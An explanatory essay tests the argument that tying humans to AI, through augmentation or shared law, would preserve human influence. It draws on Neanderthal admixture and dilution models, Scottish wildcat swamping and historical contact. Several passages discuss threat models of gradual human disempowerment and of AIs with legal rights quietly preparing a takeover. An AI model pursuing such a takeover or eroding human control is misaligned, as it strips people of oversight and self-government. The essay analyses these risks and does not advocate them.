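# Does partial integration with a dominant lineage protect the weaker one? Evidence from human prehistory and history, applied to humans and AI

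## What it means for integration to protect a weaker group

The integration argument is that humans can avoid losing control of their future to artificial intelligence (AI) by tying themselves closely to it. Its supporters accept that AI may surpass people in ability, wealth and perhaps force. They think people connected to AI through brain implants, joint work or shared laws would keep a say in their future that they would lose if they stayed separate. Nobody can test this directly yet. The closest evidence comes from the many cases in human prehistory and history in which a stronger and a weaker population met and formed some kind of partial union.

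### Two versions of the claim

One version holds that people should keep pace with AI through augmentation, using AI itself or devices connected to the brain to raise their own abilities. Vie McCoy, a researcher who announced their resignation from OpenAI on 4 December 2026, now advocates this under the name "coevolution". Huffman's *Coevolution* (2026) reproduces a post in which McCoy called for slower progress on the most advanced models and for neurotechnology that would make people smarter first, so that they could better judge whether to let AI systems improve themselves. The proposal depends largely on people gaining ability before AI pulls ahead. Torres's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already argued for a "merge" in 2017, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) explains the company's stake in a laboratory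 for brain-computer interfaces. Huffman, a software engineer, doubts McCoy's vision. He would welcome the equivalent of a mathematics chip in his head but refuse an internet connection, and he thinks McCoy's vision is closer to the latter.

The other version leaves people as they are and puts them under shared institutions with AI. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs owning property under existing law would have a reason to preserve that law, including the parts that protect human owners. A related proposal by Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, assumes that people will still have something to trade.

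### Lineages and how they end

A lineage is a population or culture that continues over generations, by descent or by teaching. A farming family is a lineage, and so is a religious order whose members have no children but train novices. The definition includes teaching because AI systems have no biological parents but learn from human writing, and newer models learn in part from older ones. When two lineages are in contact, the dominant one has more members, wealth, force or ability, and the other is the weaker one. Integration is any lasting tie between them, such as interbreeding, an alliance, a common parliament or a joint workforce.

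Admixture is interbreeding between previously separate populations. A child with one parent from each population gets about half of its DNA from each. If that child and its descendants have children only with members of one population, the other population's share of the family's DNA falls by about half each generation, to a quarter, then an eighth. Some pieces of that DNA may still persist in the wider population for thousands of generations, by luck or because they help their carriers. Introgression is this lasting entry of one population's genes into another.

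A weaker lineage can end by absorption, in which the group stops existing as a separate unit but its members' descendants live on in another group. It can also end by displacement, in which others take its place and few or none of its descendants live among them. Absorption can happen without violence. Marriages that everyone involved wanted can bring it about through dilution, in which repeated inflow from another population shrinks the group's share of ancestry.

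The oldest cases concern two extinct kinds of human, Neanderthals and Denisovans. Neanderthals lived in Europe and in western and central Asia for several hundred thousand years, until about 40,000 years ago. Denisovans were their relatives farther east in Asia. Geneticists first identified them in 2010, using DNA from a finger bone found in Denisova Cave in Siberia.

### Four things that can survive contact

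People who say that integration "protected" a group may mean different things. They may mean that its inherited traits survived, including genes, words, crops, recipes and techniques. They may mean that its members and their children lived, had food and stayed safe. Or they may mean that the group survived as a distinct group that people can name and belong to, usually with its own language or institutions.

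Influence is a group's ability to change what happens when the other side would prefer otherwise. A group that gets its way because the stronger side happens to want the same thing has not shown influence, and may not get its way when their wishes diverge. Disempowerment is the loss of influence, whether or not the group's members survive and prosper.

A weaker group's traits, its members and the group itself can all survive while the group has no influence. Imagine a fishing people of ten thousand who live around a natural harbour, and a kingdom of five million that takes the harbour over. A century later, intermarriage has spread the fishers' red hair and their way of making nets deep into the kingdom. The fishers eat better and live longer than their great-grandparents did. They still speak their language, keep a roll of members and elect a council. Then the kingdom decides to fill in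 half the harbour for a naval yard. The council objects, but the work starts on the planned date.

McCoy fears this kind of outcome and speaks of "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)", meaning that humanity is more likely to be kept by machines, like animals in a zoo, than to die out. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) compares this prospect with a worry of the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville, who in 1840 imagined an authority that would meet all its citizens' needs and keep them in perpetual childhood. More formal work makes the same distinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists permanent disempowerment separately from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and notes that people could be disempowered even if they survive and prosper materially. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit,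 Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "relative disempowerment" for an economy in which people stay wealthy while their part in economic decisions dwindles.

Distinguishing these four shows that the two versions of the integration argument concern different kinds of protection. Assadi argues chiefly that AIs would refrain from killing people and stealing their property. If he is right, people and their welfare are safer, and people would keep whatever influence their wealth can buy, which might be a good deal or very little. McCoy wants people to go on governing themselves. A historical case in which a conquered nobility kept its estates but lost its say in government would therefore support Assadi's argument and count against McCoy's hopes.

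### Preserved influence and delayed loss

Much of the disagreement about integration is over whether the weaker group's influence will last. Preserved influence outlasts the conditions that first led the stronger side to grant it, while delayed loss is influence that lasts only as long as those conditions. An observer can tell them apart only after those conditions end, by seeing whether the influence remains.

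Eighty years earlier in the harbour story, the fishers' council could veto any building in the harbour. The kingdom respected the veto because only the fishers could pilot ships through the shoals. Once the royal surveyors had charted the shoals, the kingdom no longer needed the fishers as pilots, so it stopped respecting the veto and went ahead with the naval yard. The council's influence would have been preserved if it had continued to block works that the kingdom wanted.

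The test is awkward to apply. A stronger side often has several reasons for agreeing at once, such as needing soldiers, fearing a rival and wanting quiet on the frontier, and losing one may change nothing while the others remain. The two sides also have to disagree at some point, because an observer can't tell whether an unused veto would hold. Habit can keep an arrangement going for some years after its basis has gone, so it takes time to judge the result. Where the original condition still holds, the case remains open.

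Preserved influence still needs some kind of support. If the fishers had kept their veto after they were no longer needed, something else would have been supporting it, such as courts used to enforcing it, voters elsewhere in the kingdom who saw their own rights in it, or officials from fishing families. The weaker side's protection therefore depends on whether it found another kind of support while the stronger side still needed it. Delay is valuable because it gives the weaker side time to do this, but only if it uses that time.

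A weaker group can grant authority to a stronger one without being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions to AI may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment begins when people can no longer use these to take back authority, even if nobody has tried for years.

Applied to AI, the test is what keeps an arrangement in place, rather than how generous it looks. Augmentation presumably protects people only if enhanced people can still do something AI cannot do as well or as cheaply. Shared law protects them only if AIs have more to gain from the law than from overthrowing it. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs have legal personhood and own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers they run on. It addresses why an AI with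 secure rights would not use them to prepare a quiet takeover. Part of its answer is that AIs would need the contract for protection against each other as well as against people. That may be true, but it makes human safety depend on AIs needing a protection they share with people, and leaves open what people would have left if AIs found another that covered only AIs.

### Where humans and AI differ from the historical cases

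Every case of contact is different, and all of them differ even more from the case of AI. Three differences matter most, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

Humans and AI have no common offspring, which on balance makes the outlook worse than the human cases suggest. Children of mixed marriages have often had kin and interests on both sides and served as interpreters, brokers and leaders. Even a people that vanished entirely by absorption left descendants who shared in whatever the larger group became, but humans who lost their place to AI would have no such descendants. One advantage is that AI cannot dilute human ancestry, so people could live beside it for a thousand years and remain a biological population. Traits can still cross by teaching, since models learn human languages and may pick up human tastes and moral ideas, but traits can survive this way without humans keeping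 any influence. The nearest thing to a common descendant would be a digital emulation, a hypothetical software copy of a person's mind. In AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview with Assadi, the host Daniel Filan said he would count such an emulation as human, and both men thought it would be as open to upgrading as an AI.

The AI case also differs from the historical ones because the weaker side, people, builds the stronger side and writes the first rules. The Cherokee did not draft the United States constitution, and the Tlaxcalans, a people of central Mexico who fought beside the Spanish against the Aztecs, did not train the Spanish army. This difference favours people, perhaps by a lot. They can try to shape the goals of AI systems before those systems are strong, and they can bring AI into an existing legal order. Assadi relies on this point when he contrasts gradual entry into a common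 legal order with the British arrival in Tasmania, where a far stronger society suddenly met a weaker one and the two shared no law.

This advantage is limited because a few companies and governments do the building, and most of humanity has little part in it. It may also be short-lived. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its AI agents now do three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers. As AI does more of the work on its own successors, it will be less true that the weaker side builds the stronger. People can write the rules today because they are still the dominant lineage in law and force. Any early settlement with AI therefore depends on a strength that the argument expects them to lose.

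Speed is the difference that most disadvantages humans. Weaker groups in history usually had generations to learn the stronger side's languages, weapons and courts. Kulveit and colleagues observe that human expertise takes years of training and can't be copied directly, while anyone with enough computing power can replicate an AI system and quickly retrain it for new tasks. A bargaining position that would once have lasted sixty years might now last only a few. This is the biggest problem for augmentation. Assadi asked in the interview why people could not keep being upgraded as AIs are. Filan replied that developers can record what an AI learned from and look at all of its artificial neurons, which makes an AI much easier to change than a brain. This is also some comfort, because humans can inspect and correct AI to some extent for as long as they control the machines, and no weaker people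 in the past could do that to the minds of a stronger one.

### A record tilted towards survivors

Scholars can study only groups that left evidence. For prehistory, that evidence is mostly bones, tools and DNA, including the DNA of living people. If the Denisovans had left no descendants and the finger bone that first identified them had crumbled, we would not know that they met modern humans. Other such meetings surely left no trace. For recorded history, the evidence is documents. Historians can still read the treaties that the Cherokee, the Māori and the Scots signed, but a stronger power signs treaties only with peoples who already have some standing with it. Groups that tried to attach themselves to a stronger neighbour and disappeared within a few decades rarely left an archive.

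This bias mostly makes integration look better than it was, because the groups it served worst are the most likely to be missing from the record. A smaller bias makes it look worse. When a weaker people joined a stronger one on such good terms that both changed and the old names fell out of use, historians may see one people and never count the case. We therefore can't estimate the odds that integration works by counting successes and failures among the known cases. Those cases can still show, step by step, how groups kept or lost influence. A failure among them deserves more weight than a success, because it happened even to a group that was strong or lucky enough to be remembered.

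## How repeated mixing dilutes a small population

A population usually loses its original ancestry far more slowly than a family that marries out in every generation, because only a few outsiders join it at a time. Over thousands of years, though, it can lose just as much. This can happen even if neither side is more capable than the other, and we can calculate how long it takes with simple arithmetic.

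### The arithmetic of one-way inflow

Take a population whose size stays constant because its land can feed only so many people. In each generation newcomers fill a fraction m of the places, and children of the existing members fill the rest. People choose partners without regard to origin. Let p be the share of the population's ancestry that comes from its original members. The newcomers bring none of it, so the first generation multiplies p by (1 − m), and the second multiplies what remains by (1 − m) again. After t generations the share is

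p(t) = p(0)(1 − m)^t

Suppose that newcomers fill 1 per cent of the places in a population each generation, and that a generation lasts 25 years. Half of the original ancestry is gone after about 69 generations, or 1,700 years, and 98 per cent after about 390 generations, or 9,700 years. The loss slows as less of the original ancestry remains, but it never stops, and a smaller inflow only delays it.

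In this hypothetical example, 2,400 people live beside 24,000, and 24 newcomers join the smaller population each generation. The table shows how much of the smaller population's ancestry still comes from its original members. Different conditions would give different results.

| Conditions | After 69 generations | After 390 generations | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way inflow of 1% | 50% | 2% | 0% |
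| A barrier cuts the inflow to 0.1% | 93% | 68% | 0% |
| 24 people also leave for the larger population in each generation | 51% | 10% | 9% |
| The smaller population grows by 1% a generation and the number of newcomers stays at 24 | 60% | 37% | 36% |

A barrier such as a mountain range or a rule against marrying out slows this loss, but prevents it only if the barrier is complete and permanent. If a barrier stops nine newcomers in ten, the population takes 17,000 years instead of 1,700 to lose half of its original ancestry.

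Return flow makes almost no difference at first, but it eventually stops the smaller population's original ancestry from falling to zero. The people who leave carry their ancestry into the larger population, and some of it comes back with later newcomers. The two populations end up with the same mixture, in which the smaller side's share equals its share of the starting numbers, 2,400 out of 26,400, or about 9 per cent. None of the original ancestry has disappeared overall, but it no longer identifies anyone as a member of a separate group.

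Exchange may also end long before the two sides reach that common mixture. *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans* (2012) models two-way exchange with no advantage for either side. The model best fits the 1 to 4 per cent of Neanderthal DNA in living people outside Africa when the two populations swap one pair of individuals about every 77 generations.

Growth also protects the smaller side. If its numbers rise by 1 per cent a generation while the number of newcomers stays the same, each group of newcomers is a smaller part of the whole, and the original share levels off at a little over a third. That is a demanding condition, since the population would have to be almost fifty times as large after 390 generations.

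Growth can even reverse the direction of dilution. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* (2004) describes newcomers who spread through occupied country in small groups. Each group takes in a few locals, then sends out settlers who carry some local genes and take in more locals at the next stop. After several such steps, the newcomers' own ancestry has become diluted. Later discoveries of Neanderthal DNA in living people overturned the conclusion in the paper's title, but the mechanism is sound. A population that is small overall can outnumber the newcomers where they meet, and the direction of dilution depends on who joins whose group.

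### A model of Neanderthal dilution

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, ask whether small, repeated arrivals of modern humans could have been enough to make the Neanderthals disappear. They model the Neanderthals as many small tribes of equal size. Births, deaths and movement in and out return a tribe to its usual size if it grows or shrinks. They follow a single gene that has a Neanderthal version and a modern human version. Everyone carries two copies of the gene, and people are equally likely to survive and have children whichever versions they carry.

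At the start, everyone in the tribe has two Neanderthal gene copies. A small party of modern humans then joins the tribe and replaces an equal number of its members. Interbreeding spreads the new copies through the tribe, and the mixture settles after about two reproductive lifetimes, before the next party arrives. Amadei and colleagues used data on living hunter-gatherers to estimate one such lifetime at about 24 years. If each party makes up a fraction χ of the tribe, the Neanderthal share of gene copies after j arrivals is (1 − χ)^j.

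This is the dilution formula with arrivals in place of generations. Amadei and colleagues note that it matches the classical "continent-island" model of population genetics, in which a large population sends migrants to a small one and receives none back. Their model adds the proportions of the three kinds of people and an estimate of how much individual tribes would differ by chance.

They count the replacement as nearly complete when 99 per cent of people have two modern copies, which leaves the Neanderthal version with about half a per cent of all copies. For this to take 10,000 to 30,000 years, with parties arriving every 50, 100 or 150 years, each party has to make up between 0.8 and 8 per cent of the tribe. By their formula, parties of 5 per cent arriving once a century would take about 10,300 years, and parties of 1 per cent arriving every 50 years about 26,000. In a tribe with 100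 people of reproductive age, that means five newcomers a century in the first case and two in the second.

Chance makes little difference by the end. Even with only ten tribes of 100, the average share of people with two modern copies would probably lie between 98.4 and 99.6 per cent. The model also works with a shorter period of contact. Some estimates put the overlap in Europe at 5,000 to 6,000 years, and parties of 5 per cent every 50 years would complete the process in a little over 5,000 years.

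### Does the model assume its own result?

If a model assumes that modern humans keep arriving from an unlimited source and nobody goes back, the Neanderthal share must fall towards zero whatever the other numbers are. Because the assumptions guarantee this result, it is not evidence that dilution caused the Neanderthals' disappearance. The model is still useful because it shows how small an inflow would have been enough.

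Amadei and colleagues defend assuming an unlimited source of modern humans. They estimate that there were a few thousand Neanderthals and ten to a hundred times as many modern humans, and they argue that any much larger population would work as well as an infinite one. They also cite evidence that modern humans left Africa over several thousand years, which would explain why they kept arriving. They call it cautious to leave out any advantage for modern humans, because natural selection against Neanderthals would only have sped up the replacement.

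This supports the assumption of a large source population better than the assumption of one-way flow. If equal numbers move in both directions, a source ten times as large as the Neanderthal population leaves Neanderthals with 9 per cent of the common ancestry, and one a hundred times as large leaves them with 1 per cent. Reducing their share to half a per cent would take a source about 200 times as large, which is more than Amadei and colleagues suggest. The assumption that nobody went back therefore matters a great deal. It can't be strictly true, because living people outside Africa carry Neanderthal DNA, so some of the flow must have gone the other way.

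The model's assumptions are cautious about selection but not about barriers to mixing, which it leaves out. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that some Neanderthal groups were isolated for tens of thousands of years and that mixing was probably uneven. The Institute of Natural Sciences' *No signs of genetic poverty among the last Neandertals of North-Western Europe* (2026) reports no trace of modern human DNA in late Neanderthals from that region. Amadei and colleagues expect that competition and the weaknesses of small populations also played a part in the Neanderthals' disappearance.

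Another, less obvious assumption, which matters for any argument about integration, is that each newcomer takes a place an existing member would otherwise have had. If newcomers only made the tribe larger, the Neanderthal share would fall but the number of Neanderthal gene copies would not. Copies disappear because the tribe has to return to the size its land can support.

The same arithmetic applies to any fixed number of places that outsiders help to fill, such as posts in a ministry. The assumption of an unlimited source fits AI better than it fits Ice Age Africa, because AI systems are easy to copy. If AI systems took over 1 per cent of the remaining human posts each year and people never regained any, people would hold half of the posts after 69 years. AI could therefore dilute the human share of decisions without the change looking dramatic in any single year.

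### Replacement without interbreeding

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, show that a small population can disappear through chance and migration even if it never interbreeds with the other population. They simulate bands instead of individuals. Europe and the Levant form one region with room for a fixed number of bands, all Neanderthal at the start, and Africa forms another with its own fixed number, all modern human. At each step, a random band dies out and an offshoot of another band takes over its territory. The replacement usually comes from the same region, but occasionally a band from the other region is among the candidates. Neither kind of band is better at surviving or spreading.

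When migration runs only from Africa to Europe, modern humans always replace the Neanderthals eventually, however rare the migration and whatever the size of the two populations. Most migrant bands die out, but more can arrive from Africa no matter how many times modern humans disappear from Europe. Neanderthals have no population elsewhere to return from, so the loss of their last band is permanent.

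The time this takes grows roughly with the square of the number of bands Europe can hold. Kolodny and Feldman compared their simulations with a 12,000-year overlap between the two populations. For 5,000 people living in bands of 50, they could rule out the model only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years.

One-way migration guarantees the result here too, so Kolodny and Feldman's simulations of two-way migration are more informative. One side still always disappears, but it can be either one. If bands in both regions are equally likely to send out migrants, the odds favour the larger population by nearly the square of the ratio of their sizes, so a side with ten times as many bands has odds of nearly a hundred to one. Kolodny and Feldman then made European bands ten times as likely to send out migrants, so that equal numbers moved in each direction. The Neanderthals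 still won only about one run in ten. They had an even chance only when their bands were a hundred times as likely to send out migrants.

Kolodny and Feldman also argue that a slight survival advantage would probably not have saved the Neanderthals, because chance outweighs such advantages in small populations.

Comparing the two kinds of two-way contact partly supports the integration argument. Suppose one population is ten times the size of the other. If they compete for land without interbreeding, the smaller has roughly a 1 per cent chance of taking over everything and otherwise leaves nothing. If they interbreed and people move both ways for long enough, the smaller is almost certain to contribute about 9 per cent of the common ancestry. Mixing can therefore protect a weaker lineage's inherited traits, but it does so by ending the lineage as a separate group.

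### Swamping in the Scottish wildcat

Conservation biologists see the same process in living animals. They call it genetic swamping when interbreeding replaces a rarer species' genes with those of a more numerous relative. *How admixed captive breeding populations could be rescued using local ancestry information* names wolves and partridges among the affected animals. Researchers have measured how it happened to the wildcat in Scotland.

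Domestic cats have lived in Britain for more than 2,000 years, and they can have fertile kittens with wildcats. Even so, *Genetic swamping of the critically endangered Scottish wildcat was recent* (Howard-McCombe, Jamieson and colleagues, 2023) compared the DNA of modern cats with that of museum specimens and archaeological remains, and found very little mixing before the second half of the twentieth century. No Scottish wildcat sampled had more than about 5 per cent domestic ancestry until after 1956. Every modern one, sampled between 1997 and 2018, had between 11 and 74 per cent.

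Howard-McCombe and colleagues estimate from the length of domestic cat DNA stretches in modern wildcats that the mixing began between the late 1950s and the mid-1990s. Each generation of breeding breaks inherited stretches of DNA into shorter pieces, so long stretches mean that the mixing was recent.

*Distinguishing the victim from the threat* (Senn, Ghazali and colleagues, 2018) used a simpler genetic test and found a similar collapse. Of 60 museum specimens, 54 passed as wildcats. Only 21 of 125 cats collected dead since 1989, most of them killed on roads, passed, as did none of the 19 that surveyors trapped in areas they had picked as likely to hold wildcats. Museums probably preferred cats that looked wild, which makes the museum figure too high, but the surveyors were looking for wildcats too. The paper describes the cats now living wild as a "hybrid swarm", a population that ranges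 from mostly wildcat to fully domestic with no clear dividing line.

Wildcats and domestic cats stayed apart for two thousand years, probably because they lived in different places. Persecution and habitat loss then reduced the wildcats to a breeding population of about 70 roughly a century ago. When the survivors spread back into central Scotland, they had few wildcats to mate with and many domestic cats nearby, so the separation broke down within a few decades. NatureScot's *Genetic Scorecard Indicator*, an assessment by Scotland's nature agency, suggests that the mixing may be a symptom of the wildcats' small numbers rather than the original cause of their decline.

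Even a modest inflow could have done this quickly, because a cat generation is only about three years. At an inflow of about 3.4 per cent a generation, wildcats would lose half their ancestry in 60 years. Natural selection also favoured domestic cats' immune genes, so dilution was not the only process at work. In western and central Europe, where the barrier to interbreeding has mostly held, studies typically find that only about 5 per cent of wildcats are hybrids.

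Very little of the Scottish wildcat's DNA has disappeared. Howard-McCombe and colleagues found all but 0.13 per cent of the genome somewhere among the cats they sampled, although every cat had some domestic ancestry. NatureScot suggests that hybridisation may even have saved DNA that would have vanished as the wildcats died out. Careful breeding could in theory reassemble much of the original genome, and by August 2025 conservationists had released 40 captive-bred cats in the Cairngorms. But this recovery depends on people who want wildcats back enough to breed them, protect them and keep domestic cats away.

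## How Neanderthals and Denisovans mixed with modern humans and disappeared

If modern humans diluted the Neanderthals by joining their groups, late Neanderthals should have carried more and more modern human DNA, as Scotland's wildcats came to carry more domestic cat DNA. Geneticists have found plenty of Neanderthal ancestry in early modern humans, but no recent modern human ancestry in the bones of any late Neanderthal.

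### Reading ancestry from old bones

Geneticists drill a little powder from a bone or tooth and extract the DNA, but usually very little of it comes from the person they want to study. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026), less than 1 per cent of the DNA in a typical sample could be matched to the human genome. Some of this matching DNA comes from people who have handled the bone since its discovery. Researchers filter out this contamination by keeping only fragments with a kind of chemical damage that builds up over thousands of years.

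They then compare what remains with high-quality genomes of Neanderthals, Denisovans and modern humans, and look for stretches that match one group much better than the others. The length of these stretches shows when the mixing happened, as it did for the wildcats. Geneticists measure this length in centimorgans. One centimorgan is the distance over which DNA has about a 1 per cent chance of breaking and recombining when a parent passes it on. An ancestor who lived t generations ago therefore leaves stretches that average about 100/t centimorgans. A Neanderthal five generations back would leave stretches of about 20 centimorgans, and one 500 generations back, about 0.2.

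This clock gives an average date for the mixing but little information about how long it lasted. Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter (2021), in *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*, could recover the duration in simulations only when the mixing was very recent. A date of 50,000 years ago could therefore reflect a single episode or contact over many generations.

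### Early contact left DNA in the Neanderthals

The ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals separated more than half a million years ago, but they kept meeting. Most researchers have looked for Neanderthal DNA in modern humans, but a team led by Joshua Akey, a geneticist at Princeton University, looked for modern human DNA in Neanderthals (Li, Comi and colleagues, 2024, *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans*). The team reasoned that modern humans were the more diverse population, so DNA from them should make the two copies of a Neanderthal's genome differ more than usual.

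The team searched the genomes of 2,000 living people for sequences that match Neanderthal ones. In Africans, but not in people from elsewhere, these sequences clustered in the unusually diverse parts of the Neanderthal genome. The sequences Africans share with Neanderthals therefore most likely began in modern humans and passed to Neanderthals. By this method, modern human DNA makes up 2.5 per cent of a Neanderthal genome from Vindija Cave in Croatia and 3.7 per cent of one from the Altai Mountains in Siberia.

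Fuller-Wright, in *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*, reports that a Princeton team dated three waves of contact to 250,000 to 200,000, 120,000 to 100,000, and 60,000 to 50,000 years ago, with the last wave the largest. Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026), in *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure*, also found signs in two Siberian Neanderthals of mixing about 200,000 years ago.

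The earlier contacts left no record in living people, so Akey's team concluded that the children stayed with the Neanderthals. Neanderthals thus absorbed some of the first modern humans they met. The later mixing left Neanderthal DNA in modern humans. *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity* (2025) dates this mixing to between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, somewhat later than Akey's team does, and puts the Neanderthal share at 1 to 2 per cent in living people whose ancestry lies outside sub-Saharan Africa. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago.

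The earliest mixing may have mattered much more than these small percentages suggest. Reich (2026), in *A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins*, proposes that it created the Neanderthals. In this hypothesis, relatives of modern humans spread into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago with a new way of making stone tools. They took in so many local people on the way that their descendants, the Neanderthals, got only about 5 per cent of their ancestry from the newcomers.

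Reich tested whether this could happen with a simulated Europe of 400 squares, each with room for 20 locals or 40 newcomers. The newcomers eventually took over every square, but taking in locals diluted their ancestry, as in the 2004 model of settlers spreading through occupied country. After the first hundred generations, more than half of their ancestry was typically local, and by the end only a small part of their original ancestry remained. If this happened in the real Europe, the newcomers kept their tools even though they lost most of their original genes. Reich chose simple settings to show that this was possible, so the simulation is not evidence that it happened.

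### The case for absorption

Geneticists usually infer the size of an ancient population from its genetic diversity. Li and colleagues showed that some of the Neanderthals' diversity had come from modern humans, so earlier estimates of Neanderthal numbers were too high. According to Fuller-Wright, the team lowered its estimate from about 3,400 breeding individuals to about 2,400, a cut of nearly 30 per cent, although the team's own summary gives about 20 per cent. These population estimates are effective sizes, meaning the number of breeders in an idealised population with the same diversity. The actual number of Neanderthals was probably larger.

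Akey concludes that modern humans "largely absorbed" the Neanderthals. He thinks the Neanderthal population slowly shrank until the last survivors joined modern human communities. The anthropologist Fred Smith first proposed this "assimilation model" in 1989, two decades before anyone could check it against a Neanderthal genome.

The DNA is good evidence that Neanderthals were few and that they met modern humans repeatedly, but it is much weaker evidence of how they disappeared, because the modern human DNA that Li and colleagues measured entered the Neanderthal population at least 60,000 years before its end. There is also no sign that this DNA built up over time. The Vindija Neanderthal, who lived roughly 50,000 years ago, has less of it than the Altai Neanderthal, who lived about 120,000 years ago. Two people from opposite ends of the Neanderthal range can't establish a trend, and natural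 selection may have removed some of the DNA. Still, if a steady inflow of modern human DNA had gradually caused the Neanderthals to disappear, the later genome should have more of it.

### The last Neanderthals of north-western Europe

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues tested the idea on Neanderthals who lived much closer to the time their species disappeared. They report genetic data from 27 Neanderthal remains found at ten sites in Belgium and France, all less than about 52,500 years old. Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026) says the remains came from at least 11 individuals, since several bones from Goyet, a Belgian cave, belonged to the same people. One of these individuals was a woman who lived about 45,000 years ago, and her genome is only the fifth high-quality Neanderthal genome.

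Ten individuals had enough DNA to test for modern human ancestry. They lived at most 500 generations after the two populations could first have met in Europe. If the populations had mixed in that time, the team expected to find several stretches of modern human DNA longer than one centimorgan. Four of the ten had possible stretches, but the longest was only 0.41 centimorgans. Stretches that short could be from the much older contacts, or from DNA that both populations had inherited from their common ancestors.

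Including earlier finds, geneticists now have this kind of data for 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years, and none had a recent modern human ancestor. If one in six late Neanderthals had such an ancestor, and these 16 were a random sample, the chance of finding none would be only about 5 per cent. Some Neanderthals with recent modern human ancestors may well have existed, but they were probably not common.

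Absorption by inflow would instead have left modern human ancestry in late Neanderthals. In the dilution models, modern humans join Neanderthal groups and their descendants remain there. Modern humans were in north-western Europe from around 47,000 years ago. Suppose that from then on new arrivals had made up 1 per cent of a Neanderthal group every 50 years, one of the slower rates that Amadei and colleagues considered. By the time of the Goyet woman, 2,000 years later, about a third of the group's ancestry would have been modern human, enough for Bossoms Mesa and colleagues to have detected it.

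By contrast, all 13 sequenced genomes from modern humans who lived in Europe and Asia more than 40,000 years ago contain Neanderthal ancestry. This difference may partly reflect how the two populations were spread out. If modern humans mixed with Neanderthals early in their spread, everyone descended from that mixed population would have some Neanderthal ancestry, even if later contact was rare. Neanderthals were already scattered across a continent, so the same contact would have affected only a few local groups.

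The better comparison is therefore how many people in each population had a recent ancestor from the other. Four of the 13 modern humans had a Neanderthal ancestor four to ten generations back, while none of the 16 Neanderthals had a modern human ancestor that recent. If such ancestry had been equally common in both populations, the chance of all four cases being modern humans would be about 3 per cent. The evidence for a difference is weaker than this figure implies, because the four come from only two sites and may not be independent.

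Modern human groups could still have absorbed Neanderthals, or the children Neanderthals had with modern humans. The Neanderthal groups would then have lost members without gaining any modern human DNA before they died out. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, along with mate preferences, unequal numbers, and differences in how well mixed children survived and reproduced.

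The location of the bones also matters. Dates for bone tools suggest that modern humans and Neanderthals may never have overlapped in Belgium, in which case they could not have mixed there. The Neanderthal DNA in living people is also slightly closer to the Vindija woman's than to the Goyet woman's, which suggests that most mixing happened outside north-western Europe. The difference is so small that the team could detect it only by pooling all the living people in its sample. A mixed Neanderthal group may have lived in south-eastern Europe or western Asia without geneticists having sampled any of its bones.

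### A late collapse without genetic decay

If most Neanderthals were already dying out for other reasons, their disappearance would not require many to have joined modern human groups. An old suggestion is that small numbers and inbreeding let harmful mutations build up until Neanderthals could no longer sustain themselves. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures of harmful variants and found no significant difference. With so few genomes, they could have missed a small increase, but not the steady deterioration the theory requires.

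The Goyet woman's genome also lacked the long stretches of identical DNA that children inherit when their parents are close relatives. Those stretches are common in the Neanderthals of the Altai Mountains in Siberia. Massilani and colleagues estimate that these Neanderthals lived in populations of fewer than 50, with couples as closely related as first cousins. Earlier ideas about Neanderthal inbreeding drew heavily on their bones, which came from the eastern edge of the Neanderthals' range.

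Another 2026 study, *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues), found signs of a collapse. It analysed mitochondrial DNA, a small piece of DNA that children inherit only from their mothers, adding ten new sequences to 49 published ones. Twenty of the 22 late Neanderthals in the set belonged to a single maternal lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago.

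The team also mapped archaeological sites across western Eurasia. From about 80,000 years ago, as the climate cooled, the sites became concentrated in fewer places, especially southern France, before spreading out again. Fotiadou and colleagues infer that Neanderthals from a refuge in south-western France repopulated much of Europe and largely replaced the older lineages. The number of breeding Neanderthals fell steeply from about 44,500 years ago to its lowest point around 42,000 years ago.

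The two studies broadly agree about the period before the collapse. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues estimate that the Belgian and Croatian populations separated only about 54,000 years ago, which fits a recent spread from a common source. Both studies also found a few survivors of much older lineages, including a Neanderthal from Mandrin Cave in southern France and, in Bossoms Mesa and colleagues' data, one from Couvin in Belgium.

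The two accounts differ over genetic diversity. *What Killed the Neanderthals?* (Kuta, 2026), a *Smithsonian Magazine* article about the March study, presented low diversity as a possible contributor to the Neanderthals' disappearance. Three months later, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues reported that diversity had not fallen over time and that the Neanderthals around Goyet belonged to a fairly large or well-connected population.

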